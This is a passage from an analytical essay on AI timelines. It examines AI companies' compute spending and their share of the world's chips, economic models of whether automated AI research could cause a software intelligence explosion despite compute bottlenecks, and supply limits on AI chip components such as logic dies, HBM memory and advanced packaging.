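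These figures are evidence against the slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected to start "soon", but they are a weak test of the argument about lead times. Anthropic attributes its recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The companies therefore committed to much of their 2026 spending in 2024 and 2025. If investors became more hesitant in 2026, the effect would appear in spending in 2027 and 2028.

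The companies' commitments are a better guide to whether investors wait. In November 2025 OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 GW of computing capacity while earning about $13 billion a year, according to Fortune (2025). That doesn't look like investing in small steps, but OpenAI's later figures suggest that it could still change much of what it had announced, even allowing for differences in what the figures cover. In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan notes that the July figure also includes infrastructure, which may explain part of the increase.

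OpenAI's July plan implies a slowdown. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and $856 billion over the five years to 2030, and spending grows at a constant rate after 2026, that rate is about 1.65x a year. Spending would reach about $370 billion in 2030, roughly midway between the $670 billion that uninterrupted growth of 2.2x a year from mid-2025 would give and the $200 billion that follows from the accumulating delays in the table above. At 1.65x a year, spending would pass $1 trillion in 2032.

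Anthropic's commitments are firmer. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. According to Reuters, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of this spending or would have to pay it whether or not it used the capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, summarising a Fortune article, adds that Anthropic has reserved $125–150 billion of capacity that only becomes available between 2028 and 2031. So Anthropic is reserving future capacity long before it knows what its current capacity will earn.

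These sums still imply an increase in spending well within the tenfold step that Edelman and Ho expect investors to risk at once. Spread evenly over ten years, $518 billion is $52 billion a year, a little over twice Anthropic's annualized spending in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, which is between four and five times Anthropic's rate.

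The companies thus overlap their orders, but only about one step ahead. The trillion-dollar cluster is therefore more likely to be delayed by about two years than by five, provided that OpenAI can finance its plan. In December, it was still trying to close a scaled-back funding round.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Josh You's argument starts from how much compute each leading company uses, and does not depend on how patient investors are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025. The last column shows each company's share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide.

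| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

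OpenAI's figure is among the better supported, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill comes to 1.64 million, close to the first. Anthropic's figure is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% as large. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using more of Amazon's and Google's chips. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between AI research and the rest of its business.

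The five developers together used about 38% of the world total. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were running, and their share rises to about half.

OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5x in 2025 and Anthropic's about 5.7x, on Epoch's median estimates, while the world's total compute roughly tripled. The two companies' combined compute grew 4.9x. Growth in the world's compute accounts for a factor of 3, and the remaining factor of 1.6 comes from the increase in the two companies' share of the total.

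### How long a share can grow

Josh You illustrates the limit with round numbers. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

20% → 27% → 36% → 47% → 63% → 84%

AI's share of the chip supply would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. In the sixth year, AI development would need more chips than exist.

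The example may put the limit too late. World capacity grew 2.6x in the year to November 2026, and if it kept growing at that rate, the two companies would reach 80% of it in a little over three years. The limit also comes sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grow as fast as those two. All five together have 38% of world capacity, and if their capacity grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, they would have all of it by early 2029.

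The companies will run short before they reach 100%. Other customers have long-term contracts for much of the remaining compute, and Google and Meta need much of their own to choose what their users see. The leading AI companies can buy others out, but it's expensive. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. The deal also moved compute from one leading developer to another, so it did not raise the five companies' combined share. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Josh You thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

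The projection behind AI 2027 relies on the same kind of growth. Dean expects the two or three largest developers to each have 15–20% of world compute by the end of 2027. Two of them would together have 30–40%, and Josh You's example gives 36% after two years.

### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leading companies can't increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. For the world's stock to keep growing 4x a year, the industry has to add four times as much each year as in the year before. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective every year, so spending has to grow about 3.1x a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Josh You starts from perhaps $1 trillion of capital expenditure in 2027. The second column below shows the spending required from there, and the third shows spending if it keeps growing by 70% a year, the recent rate for the largest cloud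 companies.

| Year | Spending needed for 4x growth | Spending at 70% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $9.5 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $29 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

Spending $29 trillion would take nearly a quarter of today's world output. Even on the more optimistic estimate by Genewein and colleagues, in which each dollar buys 1.5x as much computing every year, the 4x path would still cost $19 trillion in 2030. Josh You himself says only that spending would have to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

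If spending grows by 70% a year instead, the compute added each year grows by about 2.2x. Compute growth at the leading companies would therefore slow from about 4x a year to a little over 2x, even if the investment boom continued at its present pace until 2030.

Josh You does not predict a "wall" in 2029. Companies that stop increasing their spending still add to their stock of chips for years, the chips keep improving, and researchers can develop and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

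Companies can also delay the effect on their largest training runs by moving compute to them from other uses. In September 2025, Edelman and Ho thought this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one to two years. OpenAI has some room to do this. According to Epoch AI, it used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic already devotes at least 66% of its compute bill to training, research and internal use, so even if it stopped serving customers, it could raise that share by only half. It could still make its final training runs larger by running fewer experiments. Each of these shifts can be made only once, and fewer experiments would probably slow progress in software.

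The share argument has held up better than the lead-time argument so far. Josh You expected another year of roughly 4x growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and their spending is consistent with that. He also noted an early sign of slower growth in OpenAI's forecast, which puts its data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's power capacity will grow 2.5x a year from 2025 to 2027, after tripling in each of the two years before. A slowdown that begins between 2028 and 2030 would come too late to affect a forecast of AGI in 2027, but it would affect most forecasts for the 2030s.

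### Longer forecasts that rest on compute

Some forecasters expect slow progress because they think AI will need far more compute than it has now. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do every job that people can do remotely, and only a 30% chance that this happens within ten years.

He also argues from revenue. He puts the wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and calculates that Nvidia's revenue, his measure of what the world pays for AI, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially at the rate he saw in 2025. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s. He also pointed out that Nvidia's revenue had been rising in a straight line since early 2023, by an annualised $20 billion every quarter. That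 pattern does not seem to have lasted. Josh You describes growth since then as about 70% a year, whereas a straight line would have meant a lower percentage every year.

Erdil also argued that better models had not made chips more profitable. AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, about the same as when ChatGPT came out, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's was about $0.80 in 2025, and its figures for 2026 imply about $0.70. Anthropic's results are the best evidence so far that AI revenue can cover the cost of the hardware, but they come from one company that has less compute than its customers want.

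The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* is less definite than Erdil. It considers it plausible that economic limits will arrive before 2033, which was the forecasting site Metaculus's date for AGI at the time, but finds too little public data to tell whether revenue will catch up with the need for capital in time.

Erdil thinks software would not make up for the compute shortage. He argues that researchers need large experiments to find important improvements, and that many improvements work only at large scale, so gains in software efficiency would slow too if compute stopped growing. He admits that these arguments are not very strong.

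Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning needs a far larger increase in compute than earlier training methods did for the same improvement. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a company's budget, each further gain of the same size therefore requires a much larger budget.

Erdil's remaining argument is about the compute needed to run AI workers. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, because AI loses most of its advantage in speed and cost on long, varied tasks. His rough threshold is the combined computing power of all human brains, which is about 10^25 FLOP per second if each brain performs 10^15. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy ten times that much.

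On these figures, one H100 does about as much computing as one brain. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so it needs about 500 times as many to match ten billion brains. It will reach that number in 2031 if the stock keeps tripling every year, in about 2035 if it doubles every year, and in 2041 if it grows by 1.5x a year. Erdil projected that compute would grow by about 1.7x a year from the end of 2024, but it has grown much faster since then. His estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but with yearly doubling that would move the date by a little over three years.

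## The view that better software can replace more hardware

A 500-fold shortage of chips matters less if software gets more out of each chip every year. Genewein and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples annually, which would make up for the shortage in under six years without new hardware. Some researchers think software could improve far faster once AI does the research. If such a software intelligence explosion is possible, a shortage of new chips may not delay transformative AI at all.

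### How the loop would work

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an AI system that can do everything a remote researcher at a leading AI company does. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the company can run many copies on the same chips. The chips that trained a leading model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expect many millions within a few years. The copies look for better training methods, data and model designs. Each improvement lets the company run more copies, or smarter ones, on the same chips for the next round of research. AI might also speed up the design and production of chips, but Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to see what software can do alone.

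At first, an AI system might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the time needed to fall soon afterwards.

Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this second pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but real software would run into physical limits before then.

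Software progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 300 days. At r = 3, the same gain takes about 73 days. Even at r = 0.7, progress would be fast by ordinary standards. Eth and Davidson consider that pace roughly comparable to AI's current yearly gains from hardware and software together.

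### Estimating how fast it would go

The best data on r come from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Its median estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields range from 0.8 (computer chess) to 3.5 (programs that solve logic problems). Eth and Davidson put r for AI research at about 1 to 4, because efficiency measurements miss many gains in capability. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for research on fixed hardware. All the historical data come from years when compute was growing quickly, and researchers used the extra compute to test more ideas and try algorithms at scales nobody had reached before.

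Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned the argument into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation, and it also published Eth and Davidson's report.) They begin with the same figure of 1.4 and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
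| Improvements made after the main training run add further gains (× 1.45) | about 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | about 3 |
| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to exploit (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| By 2030 researchers have used up easier improvements (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Progress would stop accelerating if the final value were just a sixth lower, and nobody knows any of these adjustments that precisely. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

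Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, while compute stays the same. They assume that this immediately speeds up software progress by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. In about 60% of the simulations, software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% they produce more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent rate from hardware and software combined, or roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

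These probabilities depend much more on the initial jump in speed than on the feedback loop. If software progress jumped to a higher pace and stayed there, achieving three years of AI progress in one year would require a sixfold jump, and achieving ten would require a twentyfold jump. Davidson and Houlden's assumed range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives a 60% chance of at least a sixfold jump and a 17% chance of at least a twentyfold one. Their simulations, which include the feedback loop, give 57% and 18% before rounding. Acceleration matters a great deal in individual simulations, but those in which progress speeds up and those in which it slows down seem to roughly cancel out.

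So most of the forecast depends on how much faster research would go with 900 times the labour and no extra compute. Nobody has observed research under conditions like these. Davidson and Houlden rely partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times faster when they estimate the total speedup directly, and 28 times faster when they estimate each source of speedup separately. Other methods gave 15 and 21. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a median of 8, which is lower than all of these estimates.

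Another possible obstacle is that training a new model takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, it could finish training in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. The results hardly changed when Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation.

### The compute objection

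Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a new way to train AI takes compute. If a company has a fixed number of chips, extra researchers may eventually have nothing to do but wait for results. Davidson gives the objection a precise form in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

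Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. The weight α reflects how much compute contributes, and the exponent ρ determines how easily labour can replace it. Economists usually convert ρ into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of progress however much labour a company adds.

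Take equal weights, unchanged compute (K = 1), an exponent of −0.5 and 100 times as much labour. Since 100^(−0.5) = 0.1,

Y = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)^(−2) = 0.55^(−2) ≈ 3.3

With unlimited labour, the second term falls to zero and Y reaches its maximum of 0.5^(−2) = 4. The table gives the speed-up for other amounts of labour and other elasticities.

| Elasticity (exponent) | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
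|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (−0.5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 (0) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Small differences in the elasticity therefore have enormous effects on the ceiling. Progress would also slow again after reaching the ceiling, because each improvement would still be harder to find than the last.

Epoch AI, which raised the objection in this form, cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of about 5, so even unlimited labour could not produce the sixfold jump needed to fit three years of progress into one. According to Davidson, estimates from across the economy imply ceilings of between 2 and 100. His forecast with Houlden uses an elasticity of 1, which imposes no ceiling of this kind. At that elasticity and with equal weights, 900 times the labour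 makes progress 30 times faster, before any penalty for having too many researchers working in parallel. The same increase in labour makes progress about 10 times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.7 times faster at 0.67.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to the weight α, which Davidson treats as less important than the exponent. At an exponent of −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute has a weight of one-half, about 1,000 at one-quarter, and only about 4 at three-quarters. For a company that minimizes its research costs, the weight should match compute's share of the research budget, so heavy spending on chips suggests a low ceiling. Interviews with AI researchers for AI 2027 suggest a high one. The researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by only 40%, which implies a weight of about 0.2 at an elasticity of 1.

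### Davidson's replies

Davidson replies in part that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also mostly measure effects within a year or so. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well at first, but industries reorganise over decades, and long-run growth data fit an elasticity close to 1. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they would first have to run experiments to find out which way of working is better.

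He has better arguments about what the extra labour would do. AI researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, choose experiments more carefully, and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant labour could also check every experiment for bugs beforehand and optimise every part of the code. A washing machine factory has much less to gain from such work, so an elasticity from manufacturing may well be too low for AI research. Some improvements, such as better prompts or tools around an existing model, hardly need experiments on new models.

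The economic estimates also count only the number of workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

Davidson also disputes that the number of experiments is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Compute then limits research much less than the formula suggests, because both inputs grow together. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and better software doesn't let a company fit more of those on its chips. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's total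 supply of compute over the past decade. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet software progress did not slow down. This counts against the sceptic but isn't decisive, because the leading companies' own compute has recently grown much faster than the world's, so they may not have had to run fewer large experiments.

His estimate of the elasticity rests largely on intuition. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he places the exponent between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling. He also says that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, but in the 900-fold case above, the result already varies from 10 times to 30 times across the range.

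Taking compute bottlenecks into account, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That would be about five years of progress at the recent rate.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have used much more of it per employee as a result. The elasticity is the slope of compute per employee against wages relative to the price of compute, with both on logarithmic scales.

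Whitfill and Wu made this estimate in two ways. In their baseline version, the input to research is raw compute, and the elasticity is 2.58. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per employee, so compute and labor are strong substitutes. In the other version, the input is the number of *near-frontier experiments* a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

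The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. The baseline version uses the price of a single FLOP, which fell sharply relative to wages. The frontier version uses the price of an experiment that takes a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. In the baseline version, companies bought much more compute as it became cheaper. In the frontier version, they kept buying experiments even as the price rose, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

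In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends largely on the elasticity. If it is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, that r is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion can happen only if improvements get so much easier to find as software gets better that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

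Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the question. They had almost no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. This ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, nine times as much as went to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's estimates could still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but they warn that the frontier version could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. They also took many wages from job postings and salary websites, and their headcounts include staff who do no research.

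The assumed ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the frontier version, and it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Much of the close fit (an R² of 0.98) comes from this assumption. The same problem weakens an argument against the baseline version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the elasticity, but the elasticity changes completely. However, they also used training compute to estimate research compute, so some of that change may be an artefact.

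The baseline result is also less stable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity to 0.89, which makes compute and labour weak complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. At that value and with equal weights, the ceiling would still be about 300 times today's pace, so compute would matter little at first. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives an elasticity of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

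### The compute behind past innovations

Other evidence comes from how much compute researchers needed for earlier discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models, and added up the compute used to develop them. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Grok 4's training run was more than ten million times larger. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could test them briefly without training a whole model.

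This supports Davidson's claim that small experiments can achieve a lot, but the compute they use is rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the average grew about 2.5x a year (between 1.9x and 3.4x, allowing for statistical error). The baseline version implies that useful experiments shouldn't have to grow just because the largest models do, while the frontier version implies that they should grow as fast as training runs, by 4x to 5x a year. The observed rate falls between the two, slightly closer to the frontier version on a logarithmic scale. However, experiments used more compute where researchers had more hardware, so some of the growth may have been convenient rather than necessary.

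Barnett's totals also leave out compute that could far exceed the amount he counted. He used the experiments in published papers, which omit failed ideas and many of the large tests that companies run before they trust a new method in an expensive training run. A count of innovations also doesn't show how much each one contributed. The half that needed little compute could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

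### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

By 2026, AI was doing enough research work that economists could estimate how strong the feedback loop was without first settling the elasticity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, judge that the loop is not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in compute or human labour.

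They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

- The return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of software efficiency on capability is about 6.5, when capability is measured as the exponential of the index.
- The effect of capability on research effort is unknown.

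The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching 15% per point would have taken more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR later estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as before, which would give only about 4% per point by the same arithmetic.

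However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity went from 1.5 to 4 times its old level over the last seven points, each of those points corresponded to a 15% increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their conclusion also depends on how fast software is improving. They use 3x a year, but they also list an estimate of 10x, which covers all stages of training. If they used 10x and changed nothing else, the return to research would roughly double, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that the loop is near the threshold than that it is safely below it.

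Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If two steps in training each take half the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, efficiency only doubles. Progress would then speed up only until AI has little left to improve in the easy parts. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved by about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so AI researchers could discover excellent methods that a company doesn't have enough chips to use.

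AI labour also uses chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful for research, but chips used for coding can't run experiments at the same time. Unless more efficient software frees up compute, a company with a fixed stock of chips can add AI researchers only by cutting back on experiments or other work.

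Forecasters seem to consider a large acceleration possible but unlikely in the next few years. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These figures are much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, but they reflect the chance that AI won't be able to automate AI research by then.

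### What would separate the two versions

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. Companies could lower the cost by varying AI labour instead of hiring people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

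Doubling the labour would distinguish Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. With equal weights and unchanged compute, progress should be 47% faster if the elasticity is 2.58 and no faster if it is zero. Doubling the labour would not settle the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson, because the gain is 37% at an elasticity of 0.67 and 41% at 1, and no survey of managers is accurate enough to detect that difference. With ten times the labour, progress would be 2.3 times as fast at 0.67 and 3.2 times as fast at 1. A trial with AI researchers could include a tenfold increase.

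A trial at one point in time still wouldn't show whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Companies could check their records to see whether the experiments that led to improvements they adopted got larger as their training runs grew. They could also rank a set of ideas using small models and check whether the ranking holds for much larger ones. If it does, AI researchers can make progress with many small experiments, and the baseline version is closer to the truth. If the rankings diverge more as the difference in size increases, research needs ever larger experiments, as in the frontier version.

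A slowdown in the growth of training runs would provide another test. If a company held its largest runs at the same size while its research compute kept growing, it could run more near-frontier experiments each year. Under the frontier version, software progress should then speed up, provided the company has plenty of AI labour. Under the baseline version, only total research compute matters, so holding the largest runs at the same size should not affect the pace of research.

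## Can enough AI chips be made?

An AI chip combines the products of several factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the *logic die*, the piece of silicon that does the computing. It prints dozens of dies on each wafer, a 300 mm disc of silicon, and then cuts them out. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which sits beside the logic die and feeds it data quickly. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. This step is called *advanced packaging*, and TSMC's version is CoWoS.

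Every AI chip needs logic dies, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of these limits output. Suppose suppliers can provide logic dies for 12 million chips, packaging for 10 million and memory for 8 million. The industry can then make only 8 million chips, and more logic dies won't raise that number. If memory makers expand production by half, output rises by only a quarter, to 10 million, because packaging becomes the limit.

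Designers have put more memory in each AI chip, although using less would make a scarce supply go further. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its B300, which made up most of the company's unit sales by late 2025, has 288 GB.

### What AI can take from other buyers

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI's detailed methodology gives slightly lower figures of 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

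Neither figure in these fractions is public, so Epoch estimates both from company accounts. To estimate the supply of logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each generation of chips by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8 billion from its 3-nanometre (nm) process in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 a wafer is 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the market, so the world made about 445,000. To estimate demand, Epoch uses revenue to estimate how many chips each designer sold, adds chips still in stock, and multiplies by the silicon, packaging and memory in each chip. It also allows for parts that fail and for the two months or more between making the parts and selling the chip. The results agree well with other analysts' figures. For example, TrendForce, a market research firm, put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, and Epoch's estimate is 69%.

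A chip designer who needs more of a part can either take it from other buyers or wait for new factories. AI chips already use 90% of HBM, so taking the rest would raise AI chip output by only 11%. Raising AI's share of advanced logic from 12% to 50% would quadruple its supply of logic dies without new factories, but would leave less for phones and PCs. Epoch considers logic a softer limit because AI companies can outbid other customers for it.

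TSMC considers more than price when it allocates capacity. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that TSMC prefers products with steady demand, such as ordinary processors, and customers who commit early. When Google asked for many more AI chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

As AI chips move to newer processes, there is also less capacity to divert to them. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3 nm process, and Patel estimates that a gigawatt (GW) of them takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers. At the late-2025 rate of about 1.8 million wafers a year, the world's entire 3 nm output would be enough for 32 GW.

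Epoch's counts imply that chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or roughly 14 GW at the 1.1 kilowatts each that OpenAI's data centres seem to need. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year while chips become 1.26x more energy-efficient, the power drawn by each year's new chips will double, to 28 GW in 2026 and 56 GW in 2027. TSMC's 3 nm output grew by a third during 2025. If it keeps growing at that pace for two more years, it will be just enough for 56 GW of AI chips, with nothing left for phones. This isn't a strict limit, because some AI chips will still use the older 5 nm process and later ones will use 2 nm. But the 12% figure for 2025 is a poor guide to how much spare logic capacity there will be in 2028.

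### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

The scarcest part has changed since 2024, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes. The share of each part that the four designers used shows the change:

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

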